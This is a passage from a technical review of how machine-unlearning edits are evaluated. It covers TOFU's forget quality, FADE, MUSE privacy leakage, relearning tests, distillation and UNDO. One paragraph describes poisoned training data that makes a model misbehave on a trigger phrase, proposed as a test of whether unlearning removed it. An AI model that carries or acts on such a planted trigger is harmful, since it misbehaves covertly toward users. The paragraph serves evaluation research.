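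The main weakness of the measure is that it has no baseline for chance variation. Each r compares one edited model with one retrained model, and retraining scores 1 only because the retrained model is compared with itself. Two models retrained from different seeds would also differ in how many altered copies they recognise. Until r is measured between such models, we can't tell how much of the residual knowledge that Hsu and colleagues found on 7% of the forget set comes from forgotten data.

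Hsu and colleagues also prove that edited and retrained models will disagree near some inputs even if they satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning, which they call inevitable. "Inevitable" is too strong. The theorem assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, and the disagreement probability it guarantees is no more than 2δ / (1 − e^−ε). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 0.003%.

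## Tests for language models with few retrained references

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, ruled out using the 2023 competition's scoring method on language models because training and editing more than 500 of them would cost too much. Instead, they compared one edited model with one retrained model over many questions, a compromise other benchmarks have made too.

The retrained model is usually a compromise too, because the developer repeats only the fine-tuning of an existing pretrained model, leaving out the forget set. This gives a true reference only if the pretraining data didn't contain what the edit is supposed to remove.

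### Invented authors

To make sure of that, Maini and colleagues invented the facts. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. In a trial run, it gave most authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". To keep such patterns from pretraining out of the data, the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs to get the original models. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

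For each forgotten question, the *Truth Ratio* compares the probabilities of wrong and right answers:

R = [average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over five wrong answers] / P(reworded right answer)^(1/length)

The exponent, which uses length in tokens, keeps long answers from looking unlikely merely because they are long. The right answer is reworded because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence especially likely. For example, when a question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, the right answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. A model that has learned this fact might give the right answer a score of 0.8 and the wrong ones an average of 0.4, for a ratio of 0.5. A model with no information about her would score them about equally, for a ratio near 1.

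### Forget quality

The tester now has one list of ratios from the edited model and another from the retrained one. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* looks for the value at which the two lists differ most. If 60% of the edited model's ratios are below 0.7, but only 45% of the retrained model's are, the gap at that point is 0.15. The test statistic D is the largest such gap. With n questions per model, the p-value is approximately

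p ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²)

Maini and colleagues call this p-value *forget quality* and treat a high value as a sign of good forgetting. But a p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the size of the gap:

| Questions per model | Gap needed to reject at the 5% level | p-value for a gap of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 200 | about 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 400 | about 0.10 | 0.0002 |

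The same gap of 0.15 passes easily when the developer removes two authors and fails badly when the developer removes twenty. Reporting D itself and fixing a margin in advance would avoid this.

In one of the benchmark's own checks, Maini and colleagues compared their retrained models with the pretrained Llama 2, which had never seen any of the authors. The p-value was 0.165 on 40 questions, 0.030 on 200 and 0.003 on 400. These p-values imply a gap of about 0.25 on 40 questions and 0.13 on 400, so the model passed with the larger gap and failed with the smaller one. Maini and colleagues describe the pretrained model as indistinguishable from the retrained ones, although two of its three p-values are below 0.05. The pretrained model can't have kept any trace of the forgotten authors. More likely, the test detected that it hadn't learned from the retained authors how such answers usually go.

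None of the four edits in the original benchmark reached a p-value of 0.05 on the two-author set, even though the test is most lenient there. On the ten-author set, some edits had high forget quality but sharply reduced the model's general performance. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may find right and wrong answers equally unlikely, and so match the retrained model's ratios. They therefore report forget quality next to a separate score for usefulness. A ruined model can still fail the test, as one with random weights did, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ on 400 questions.

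### Questions are not training runs

A second problem is that the test counts questions as its repeated observations. A test with four hundred questions can show that this edited model differs from this retrained one, but not whether the edit caused the difference, because two retrained models would also differ from each other.

Suppose a new training seed moves the logarithm of every Truth Ratio up or down by the same random amount, with a standard deviation one fifth as large as the spread between questions. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, two models retrained on identical data would fail the test more often as questions are added, from less than 1% of the time with 40 questions to about 39% with 400.

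Results may vary much more between runs of the edit than between runs of retraining. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, ran each procedure three times on TOFU with Llama 2. The average Truth Ratio was 0.669 ± 0.002 for the retrained models and 0.738 ± 0.149 for SCRUB. A single run of SCRUB could have a Truth Ratio close to the retrained value or far from it, so its forget quality would describe only that run.

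Lu and colleagues also propose an edit that rewards the model for answers that a classifier doesn't trace back to the forget set. The edited model's answers to forgotten questions overlapped with the true answers about as much as the retrained model's (0.41 against 0.38). But its average Truth Ratio was 0.564, closer to the original model's 0.508 than to the retrained model's 0.669.

The test also doesn't account for which ratio belongs to which question. Suppose the retrained model has a ratio of 0.5 on half the questions and 1.5 on the rest, while the edited model has the reverse. The two lists are identical once sorted, so D is 0 and the p-value is 1, although the models' ratios differ on every question.

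The obvious check is to compute forget quality between two retrained models. Maini and colleagues did this for models fine-tuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of the authors, using only questions that neither model in a pair was trained on. The p-values were 0.87, 0.77 and 0.99, which is reassuring, but the last two come from only 40 questions, and the 0.77 corresponds to a gap of exactly 0.15. The models were also trained on different numbers of authors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

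### Comparing the answers a model would give

Forget quality also depends on which wording counts as the right answer. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove two authors from a Llama 3.1 model. The edited model looked similar to the retrained one on the reworded answers but not on the original wording, and its sample outputs still repeated the training answers word for word.

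Their alternative, *FADE*, lets the models supply the answers. The tester draws 100 answers to each question from each model, then computes how likely both models find them:

FADE = average of log(P_retrained / P_edited) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(P_edited / P_retrained) over the edited model's answers

FADE is the sum of the KL divergences between two models in both directions, so it is zero only if the models give every answer the same probability. Cho and colleagues also computed it between models retrained with three different seeds, as a baseline with no editing involved. None of the five edits they tried had a FADE as low as this baseline. One had nearly perfect forget quality after removing twenty authors and kept the model's general ability, but its FADE was still far above the baseline.

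One question in the forget set asks what the father of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa does for a living. The table gives some of the published scores as probabilities. The edited model here learned to prefer other responses, including refusals, to the forgotten answers.

| Answer | Retrained A | Retrained B | Retrained C | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 15% | 41% | 18% | 1 in 900 million |
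| A professional videographer | 30% | 6% | 0.2% | 1 in 1.8 million |
| A dietitian | 3% | 0.07% | 0.002% | 1 in 10 million |

Cho and colleagues say that the retrained models consistently agree on a set of likely guesses, but the agreement is looser than that suggests. Model A assigns "videographer" about 180 times the probability that C does, although this exaggerates the difference because the answers were chosen from A's most likely ones. Still, the edited model's probabilities are in a different range from those of the retrained models.

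Three retrained models show roughly how much retrained models vary, but they are too few for a significance test at the 5% level. If an edited model came from the same distribution as k retrained models, it would be the most extreme of the group with probability 1/(k + 1). That probability is 25% with three retrained models, and reducing it to 5% requires nineteen.

FADE is also a poor guide to how much of the data's influence is left. It has no upper limit, and a single kind of answer that one model almost never gives can dominate it. Several edits had a higher FADE than the unedited model because their outputs had moved further from a retrained model's, which doesn't mean they retained more of the data's influence.

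### Detecting that someone edited the model

Differences this large should make an edited model easy to recognise. When asked about the father's job, the edited model in the table sometimes answers that its understanding doesn't cover the subject. By the published scores, that answer is about 10²⁷ times as likely from the edited model as from a retrained one, so a tester with both models could identify the edited one from a single such answer. Other edited models were recognisable because they repeated one word or produced unrelated text.

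Image generators show the same pattern. When Cho and colleagues prompted models retrained without Van Gogh's work for a picture in his style, the models produced pictures in some other recognisable style. Models edited with two popular methods produced pictures with no particular style, but only for the forgotten artists, so an outsider could tell which artists the developer had removed. Lu and colleagues raise the same concern about language models that learn to refuse, because their refusals reveal who asked for deletion.

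A tester doesn't necessarily need both models. Cho and colleagues cite *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting edits from a language model's outputs, as evidence that edits often leave traces. Such a detector is a decision rule like those in the (ε, δ) definition. If it correctly labels 95% of edited models and 95% of retrained ones, ε must be at least 2.9 when δ is 0. This bound holds only if the tester runs the detector on retrained models, because a detector that separates edited models from *original* ones may be detecting the change the edit was supposed to make.

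Users may still want refusals, since a retrained model will confidently give a made-up profession for the father. Yoon and colleagues accept that such answers can be undesirable, but argue that a developer who prefers refusals should describe them as a chosen policy about outputs and not claim to match retraining.

### Membership inference on language models

MUSE, the benchmark built on BBC news articles, uses its retrained model to calibrate a membership inference attack. The attack looks at the tokens in a passage that the model finds least likely, on the theory that text from the training data contains few real surprises. Lee and colleagues measure how well this separates forgotten articles from unseen ones, and define

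privacy leakage = (AUC of edited model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

They set up the AUC so that a value near 0 means the forgotten articles still look like training data, and a value near 1 means they look even less familiar than unseen articles. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, which makes it possible to convert the published scores back:

| Model | Privacy leakage | AUC |
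|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8% | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent, plus a penalty for changed outputs on the retain set | −96.1% | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent | +5.2% | 0.49 |
| NPO | +24.4% | 0.58 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on the retain set | +108.1% | 0.98 |

Lee and colleagues count an edit as a success if the attacker's AUC is within 5% of its AUC on the retrained model, which is about 0.47. Plain gradient ascent came within 0.2 percentage points of passing, even though it had wiped out the model's ability to answer any question. The range is also too narrow to base on one retrained model. It runs from about 0.45 to 0.49, so an edit that reduced the attacker to pure guessing (an AUC of 0.5) would fail. Nobody knows how far the 0.47 would move if the model were retrained with another seed.

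Dividing by the retrained model's AUC doesn't help if the unseen text was badly chosen. On TOFU, Lu and colleagues found that a similar attack had an AUC of 0.997 on retrained Llama 2 models, which had never seen the forgotten authors. They suspect that the forgotten and unseen questions differ in style. The original model's AUC was 1.000, so its privacy leakage by the MUSE formula would be 0.3%, and a model that nobody had edited would pass. On a second dataset, of scientific abstracts, the AUC was 0.58 for retrained models and 0.91 for the original, which leaves room to detect a difference.

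A better comparison set fixes this. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) generated unseen authors for TOFU with the original prompts and the same version of GPT-4.

All these attacks were easier because the models had been trained on the forget set recently, during fine-tuning. A passage in pretraining data may appear only once among hundreds of billions of tokens. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that models memorise a text less when the same number of copies is spread through a larger corpus, and that they can forget it if it doesn't appear again later in training. An attack on pretraining data may therefore fail even on the original model, in which case its failure on the edited model would not be evidence that the edit worked.

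### Testing the measures

Dorna and colleagues also checked whether common measures of forgetting detect knowledge. They trained 30 small Llama models on facts about twenty TOFU authors, in formats ranging from questions to biographies, and 30 on similar material without those facts. They computed how often each of 12 measures ranks a model with the knowledge above one without it. They then rounded the weights of edited models to 4 bits, which can't add knowledge, and checked whether the measured knowledge rose. A score of 1 in the last column means that the measured knowledge did not rise.

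| Measure | Separates models with and without the facts (AUC) | Stability after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Membership inference, least likely tokens | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Word overlap with the answer | 0.79 | 0.93 |

*Extraction strength* measures how little of an answer the model needs to see to complete the rest. If it needs the first 5 tokens out of 20, the score is 0.75. Dorna and colleagues rate it the most reliable measure overall. With 30 models in each group, an AUC near 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the order of the top three in the middle column could easily change. The low stability of membership inference is a larger and more worrying difference, because it suggests an edit can pass the attack while the information is still in the weights.

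The study didn't include forget quality. It tested whether measures can distinguish models that have the knowledge from models that don't, which is easier than recognising whether an edited model matches one trained without the data. A measure on which lower is always better can have a perfect AUC on this task and still give a better score to an edit that falls below the retrained model.

Their ranking of edits can place an edit above the retrained model it is supposed to match. It takes the harmonic mean of scores for forgetting, privacy and usefulness, each from 0 to 1. The retrained model scores 1.00 for privacy and 0.99 for usefulness but only 0.31 for forgetting, because it can still guess some answers, so its total is 0.58. An edit with the same privacy and usefulness but a forgetting score of 0.63 would get 0.83. Among the edits tested, SimNPO came first with 0.53, and its forgetting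 score of 0.32 was close to the retrained model's. Unlike the forgetting score, the privacy score compares edits with the retrained model, which kept edits that forgot more than that model from winning.

Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers run TOFU without its retrained reference model and count any failure to produce the answer as forgetting.

### What each substitute leaves out

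Yoon and colleagues want every claim to name its reference model. They also ask developers to report usefulness relative to that model, instead of treating preserved usefulness as a separate requirement. When full retraining is infeasible, they accept three substitutes, each of which fails to represent a different aspect of it: a smaller retraining study, an earlier checkpoint, or a repeat of only the training stage that used the forget set.

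TOFU and MUSE repeat only the fine-tuning, which can't remove anything the model learned in pretraining. This works for invented authors, who aren't in the pretraining data. If a real author's books were in that data, the "retrained" model would have been trained on them too, and an edited model could match it perfectly while retaining information from the books. All the models also start from the same pretrained weights, so the comparison leaves out the variation between pretraining runs.

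A smaller study can retrain from scratch, but its result may not carry over to the full model. The findings from Hubble suggest that if the small corpus contains as many copies of a text as the large one, the study will overstate how much the full model memorised, because the text makes up a bigger share of the small corpus. A smaller network may also memorise less, which would lead the study to understate it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

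An earlier checkpoint hasn't seen the forget set, but it has also missed all the later training data. The pretrained Llama 2 in the TOFU checks is such a checkpoint, and on 400 questions the test distinguished it from the retrained model. The problem is worse in pretraining, where the forget set is usually scattered. If it consists of 100 documents at random positions, the first appears on average about 1% of the way through the run, and a checkpoint from that early can barely model language.

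### Models trained in pairs

Researchers can avoid these substitutes if someone plans the comparison before pretraining. Wei and colleagues pretrained four pairs of Llama-style models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion tokens of text. In each pair, the standard model learned from ordinary web text, and the perturbed model learned from the same text in nearly the same order, with extra passages inserted, including book excerpts, biographies and test questions. Because the standard model was pretrained without the insertions, it can serve as the reference for an edit meant to remove all of them from the perturbed model.

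The researchers chose at random how often each passage appears, from 0 to 256 times. The passages with zero copies come from the same sources as the others, so a membership inference attack can't succeed just by detecting a difference in style. They also help compensate for having only one model for each combination of size, corpus and data. Suppose the perturbed model's average log probability per token is 0.8 higher than the standard model's on inserted passages, and 0.1 higher on passages with zero copies. The 0.1 can't come from memorising those passages, so it probably reflects a general difference between the two runs. Subtracting it leaves 0.7 as an estimate of what the insertions contributed. The subtraction corrects for a shift that affects all passages equally, but not for one that affects only some of them.

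The pairs have limits as references. Someone who wants to remove only the biographies would need a model trained on everything else, including the other insertions. Wei and colleagues trained three extra models, but each included only one category of insertions instead of leaving one out. The insertions also displace a little ordinary text because training sequences have a fixed length, so the standard model was trained with other text in place of the forget set. The effect should be small, since the insertions make up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. Models pretrained on filtered data form similar pairs, and researchers have used them as controls for relearning.

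### Derived capabilities

The tests described so far in this section measure whether a model retains the content of the forget set. Yoon and colleagues argue that a test should also look for *derived capabilities*, which are skills or habits that a model learned from the data and can use elsewhere. In their example, a developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission, and later has to remove them. A model that refuses to answer those problems would pass most benchmarks, but it may still have the general improvement in mathematical reasoning that the developer wanted from the solutions.

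They propose testing such skills on new problems and comparing the result with the reference model. Suppose the original model solves 70% of a set of unseen problems, the retrained model 55% and the edited model 69%. Then the edit has removed almost none of the benefit of training on the forbidden solutions, whatever the edited model outputs when asked about them. If the edited model solved only 40%, the edit would have removed too much. Benchmark scores can vary by 2 points or more between training seeds, so a benefit of 1 or 2 points would be hard to detect with one reference model.

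Poisoned data makes a cleaner test. An attacker might add examples that teach a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and the tester can count how often the phrase still triggers the misbehavior after the edit. A model retrained without the poisoned data should misbehave no more often on that phrase than on any other. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which existing edits often failed to remove the effects of several kinds of attack on several kinds of model.

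The last proposed test is to train the edited model a little further, or compress it, and check whether the forgotten material comes back more easily than it would in the reference model.

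## Relearning speed and surface behaviour

Two models can give the same output for every possible input and still respond differently to further training. A network with two weights can show this. For input x, its output is a · w · x. Suppose training on the forget set brought both weights of the original model to 1, so that it gives the correct answer, 1, when x is 1. An edit then cuts a to 0.01 and leaves w at 1. The retrained model had no data that would change either weight, so both are still at their starting value of 0.1. Both models now compute 0.01 · x, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

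Training both on the forgotten example, by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, separates them quickly:

| Steps | Output of the edited model | Output of the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 34 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Each step changes *a* in proportion to *w* and *w* in proportion to *a*. Because *w* is large in the edited model, *a* recovers almost at once, while in the retrained model both weights have to grow from near zero.

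In a deep network, w corresponds roughly to the early layers, which turn an input into internal features, and a to the last layers, which turn those features into an answer. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) similarly explain the behaviour of edited language models by noting that a small change near the output can alter the answers sharply while the features in earlier layers stay almost the same.

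In a relearning test, the tester trains the edited and retrained models on the same further data, with the same settings, and compares their *recovery curves*, which plot performance on the forget set against the number of training steps.

### Relearn time and the anamnesis index

The simplest summary of a recovery curve is the *relearn time*. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines it as the number of passes over the forget set that an edited model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on it. Demanding the exact original accuracy can be misleading, because a model may come close quickly and then take very long over the last fraction of a point. The *anamnesis index* (AIN) therefore stops the clock when accuracy is within a margin of α% of the original, and divides by the relearn time of a retrained model:

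AIN = relearn time of the edited model / relearn time of the retrained model

In the two-weight example with a margin of 10%, the edited model needs 15 steps and the retrained model 34, so the AIN is 0.44. According to *Machine Unlearning*, a value near 1 indicates effective unlearning and a value much lower than 1 indicates leftover information. A value well above 1 is also a mismatch, because the edited model then needs many more steps to learn the data than a model trained without it.

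The result depends on the margin. With a margin of 50%, the relearn times in the example are 6 and 24 steps, and the AIN falls to 0.25 for the same models. The result also depends on the training settings. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a newer measure of relearning speed and examines how its score changes with the step size. As the title suggests, it treats a longer delay as better. That may suit a developer who wants to stop people from restoring a capability, but a developer who claims to match retraining should aim for the retrained model's delay.

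### Imitating a model trained on filtered data

Real edits seldom match a retrained model's outputs closely, so an edited model may relearn quickly just because the edit was poor. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ruled out this explanation by giving the edit an unrealistic advantage. They trained a model without the data, which they call the oracle, and then trained the original model to imitate its outputs.

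They did this in two settings. In the first, the original model had 100 million parameters and learned from 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. The oracle had the same design and learned only from the billion English tokens. In the second, a model with 300 million parameters learned all four arithmetic operations mixed with English text, and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction. Extra English text replaced the multiplication and division, so both models trained for the same 1,000 steps.

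In the imitation step, called *distillation*, the model being trained (the student) adjusts its weights to reduce the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the oracle's on each text. The texts included both retained and forgotten material, so the student also learned to respond to Korean as a model that had never trained on Korean would. Lee and colleagues report that the KL divergence tended to zero, which they describe as effectively perfect agreement in behaviour.

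They then trained each model on forgotten material for 500 steps. In the language setting, this was about 8 million tokens, or 0.8% of the Korean text the original model had learned from. They measured performance every five steps on text or problems not used in the relearning. To avoid depending on one lucky setting, they repeated each run at ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001, and at each step took the best result any of the ten had reached.

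The student that started from the original model relearned much faster than the oracle in both settings and at every learning rate. Its outputs matched the oracle's about as well as any edit could achieve, but its weights still held something that made Korean or multiplication easier to learn.

### Starting from random weights

Lee and colleagues trained a second student on the same outputs and texts, but from random weights, to test whether the first student relearned quickly because of the imitation itself or because it had read Korean during the imitation. The second student also came to agree with the oracle, and its relearning speed closely matched the oracle's. Since the two students differed only in their starting weights, the first student's faster relearning must come from what the original model's weights contained.

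Some of the head start may have come from extra training in general rather than knowledge of Korean, because the first student's weights had already been through a full training run when the imitation began and the second student's had not. A stricter control would start a third student from a model trained on English and some other language. Extra training is a less likely explanation in the arithmetic setting, because the second student and the oracle trained for the same number of steps there and learned at about the same speed.

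Starting the student from random weights also works when the teacher is an ordinary edited model. Lee and colleagues applied three edits to the original models, then trained students to imitate the edited models. One edit, MaxEnt, trains the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens on the forget set. In the arithmetic setting, it reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. The students relearned far more slowly than the edited models they imitated, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The weakest result came from RMU, an edit that pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set towards a random direction. After RMU, accuracy in the arithmetic setting was 6.8% on the forgotten operations and only 62% on the retained ones, so the student had a worse teacher.

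These students take as many training steps as the original model did, so the developer saves little computation compared with retraining. The method saves labelling instead, because filtering requires someone to find all the unwanted material in the pretraining data, while the edits in these experiments used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of that data. However, the method is awkward for deletion requests because the student still trains on the unfiltered text, including the forget set, with another model's predictions as targets.

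A compromise, called UNDO, damages the edited model instead of discarding it. The developer replaces the edited weights θ with

(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model is lost. The developer then repairs the damaged model by distillation from the undamaged one. More damage gave slower relearning and a longer repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO relearned about as slowly as the oracle, for 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining. On a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, where the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining, UNDO also slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average.

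Developers who plan for removal before training can also use gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024. It masks gradients during training so that chosen knowledge collects in particular weights, which the developer can later delete. As with an edit, the control for relearning is a model trained without the data.

### Language models that relearn from harmless data

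Hu, Fu and colleagues reported in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, which first appeared in 2024, that training an edited language model on harmless, related text could bring back material it no longer produced. That result has held up, and the procedure is now a standard test. In August 2026, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues ran the test on both an edited model and a retrained one in *Distance Is Not Enough*.

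The experiments used TOFU's invented authors and Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each model was trained for one more pass over the retain set, the forget set or both. The table shows extraction strength averaged over three sizes of forget set. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest. The first five rows are for the smaller model.

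| Model | Before | After the retain set | After the forget set | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, 1B | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent, 1B | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO, 1B | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU, 1B | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Pruning, 1B | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |
| Retrained, 3B | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| RMU, 3B | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

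RMU on the larger model shows that a surface measure can be very misleading. Before relearning, the edited model's extraction strength was within 0.01 of the retrained model's, and its general usefulness was nearly the same (0.664 against 0.658). After one pass over both sets, extraction strength was 0.755 for the edited model and 0.082 for the retrained model.

The retain-set column gives the clearest evidence in the table. The authors in the retain set are unrelated to the forgotten ones, so training on them can't teach a model the forgotten facts. This training left the retrained 1B model's extraction strength unchanged but more than tripled that of the model edited by gradient ascent, so the edited model must already have had the facts in its weights.

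Chen and colleagues explain why harmless data can have this effect. In a linear layer, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the activity of its input, so training on retained text changes only weights whose inputs are active on that text. If the edit suppressed the forgotten answers by changing such weights, training on retained text can reverse it. An edit to weights whose inputs are active mainly on forgotten text will survive this training, though not necessarily training on the forget set.

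From this they derive a score called FRAG, which measures how closely the edit's changes line up with weights that matter for the forget set, minus how closely they line up with weights that matter for the retain set. Over 30 edited models, FRAG's rank correlation with the rise in extraction strength after training on both sets was −0.78. The correlation for the total distance the weights had moved was −0.36. The pruning method in the table follows the same principle and sets such weights to zero. It came closest to the retrained model's recovery, but it reduced general usefulness to 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the retrained model.

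All experiments used a single seed. RMU's rise of 0.64 is far too large to attribute to seed variation, given that the retrained model rose by 0.007. Pruning rose by 0.049, and several seeds would be needed to rule out seed variation as the cause.

### A small change after relearning can be meaningless

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, without targeting any particular knowledge, and tested it on cybersecurity questions. Accuracy barely fell, from 58.3% to 56.2%, and further training on retained data lowered it by another 2.7 points. Judged only by the change during relearning, the noise looked more robust than pruning, which changed by 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues call this robustness "vacuous" because the noise had removed almost nothing that relearning could recover.

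A tester should therefore report performance before and after relearning as well as the change. Starting performance can also be too low. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the original model's average error on Korean text was 3.5. A model that spread its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would score 12.5. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set pushed the error to between 31 and 35, depending on the learning rate. An edited model that starts with such a high error must first get back to the level of even guessing, which lengthens its relearning time for reasons unrelated to what it retains. These edited models still relearned quickly, which strengthens the evidence that they retained some Korean.

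### Slower than the retrained model

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found that some edited image generators recovered forgotten content more than a retrained generator did, and others less. They edited small generators to stop producing the digit 1 or male faces, then trained each edited generator for 50 steps on 20 forgotten pictures. They generated 128 pictures, measured the change in the share of forgotten content, and divided it by the change in a retrained generator. A ratio of 1 would be a match.

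For male faces, the four edits had ratios from 1.33 to 1.53. For the digit 1, the ratios were between 0.26 and 0.32 for five edits and 0 for plain gradient ascent. The gradient ascent result means little because that edit left the generator unable to produce recognisable pictures.

Each ratio comes from a single run, but the published values allow a rough check on sampling noise. They are consistent with an increase of 70 male faces out of 128 for the retrained generator and 93 to 107 for the edited ones. The smallest gap between the two, 23 faces, is about three times the standard error from sampling the pictures, so chance in the pictures is unlikely to explain it. This check does not cover variation between training seeds, which nobody measured here.

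Relearning can also find a difference that a test of outputs misses, as it did for the faces. A membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.502 on the original generator's male faces and 0.503 after the edit called UNO, so it had no power even before the edit.

Mandal and Gottwald interpret the slow recovery of the digit 1 as a sign that the edits removed the data. Slow recovery is evidence against the generator having kept much hidden information about the digit. But an edited generator gains about 30 ones when a retrained generator gains 111, so it doesn't match retraining. Something in the edit has made the digit harder to learn than it would be for a model that never saw it.

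Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, report an even larger overshoot in image classifiers. Their test averages the edited model's internal features for five pictures of a forgotten class and uses the average as the output weights for that class, with no gradient steps. The table shows the resulting accuracy on the forgotten classes, averaged over three experiments. The forget set was one class of CIFAR-10 or ten classes of CIFAR-100.

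| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 58.7% | 44.6% |
| Boundary Expand | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fisher forgetting | 23.9% | 96.7% |
| Spotter, weak dispersion | 62.1% | 88.3% |
| Spotter, strong dispersion | 0.2% | 3.0% |

The retrained models had never seen the forgotten classes, so their 58.7% and 44.6% come from ordinary learning. Features that distinguish the other animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 are evidently good enough to learn a new class from five examples. Boundary Expand moves the forgotten class into an extra output, which the developer then drops. This leaves the features almost intact, and the test recovers nearly everything.

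Ha and colleagues propose Spotter, an edit that scatters the internal features of forgotten pictures so that their average is useless. They count the 0.2% as the best result, and it may be for someone who wants to keep a face recogniser from relearning a person, but it is 58 points below the retrained model's result. The version with weaker dispersion is within four points of the retrained model on CIFAR-10 but 44 points above it on CIFAR-100.

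### Different tests, different answers

Ha and colleagues also tried the usual relearning test, one pass of fine-tuning on a few forgotten pictures. It recovered little from most of the edited models, although the averaged features of the same classes could restore most of the accuracy. A tester who ran only the relearning test would have wrongly concluded that the edits were durable.

The control moves with the test too. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied the five-picture test and a new test of its own to ten forgotten classes, with both retrained and edited classifiers:

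| Model | Five-picture test, average | Range | New test, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 70% | 39% to 86% | 23% | 4% to 54% |
| Edited by fine-tuning | 59% | 33% to 92% | 15% | 2% to 39% |

A recovery of 50% would be low for a retrained model on the first test and high on the second, so no fixed amount of recovery can count as a failure. On both tests, the edited models recovered somewhat less than the retrained ones on average. On the first, the edited model's recovery on individual classes ranged from 47 points below the retrained model's to 22 points above it. The average gap across the ten classes was 10.5 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance.

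Settings can also remove a test's power altogether. If the optimizer or learning rate is too weak to improve either the edited or the retrained model, their recovery curves will agree whether or not the models match. Lee and colleagues searched over ten learning rates, which protects against this. Taking the best of ten runs makes every model's recovery look faster, so the retrained model has to get the same search.

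A relearning run can also be too long to distinguish the models, because every model eventually learns the material and the curves meet again. In the two-weight example, the outputs differ by 0.77 after 15 steps but by only 0.10 after 34.

### Old knowledge or ordinary learning

Xu and colleagues studied how far edits to language models can be reversed. They call forgetting *reversible* if brief training nearly restores the original model's accuracy on the forget set, and *catastrophic* if the edit also damages performance on the retain set. Forgetting can be either, both or neither, which gives four cases.

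The learning rate used for an edit can determine whether relearning restores the model's accuracy. Researchers applied gradient ascent to the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B for 100 deletion requests in a row. With a learning rate of 0.000005, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and relearning on the forget set raised it to 80.0%. With a learning rate six times as high, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1%, because the edit had destroyed the model. Before any relearning, the researchers' measure of how far the internal features had moved was much larger in the second case (133 against 12), so a tester could use it as a warning that the model might not recover.

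These experiments use the original model as the comparison, which limits what "reversible" can mean. A retrained model would also improve if trained on the forget set. If it reached the original's accuracy within the same budget, its forgetting would also count as reversible under the definition, although it had nothing to recover.

The source of the relearning data helps separate the two. Xu and colleagues found that training on the forget set restored accuracy faster than training on retained or unrelated data. One edit that changes only selected weights seemed irreversible, because accuracy on the forget set rose only from 37.8% to 46.9% after training on retained data and, in another run, from 27.8% to 31.5% after training on unrelated data. But in their main experiments, which used other edits, as little as a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Anyone who calls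 an edit irreversible therefore has to specify which data failed to reverse it.

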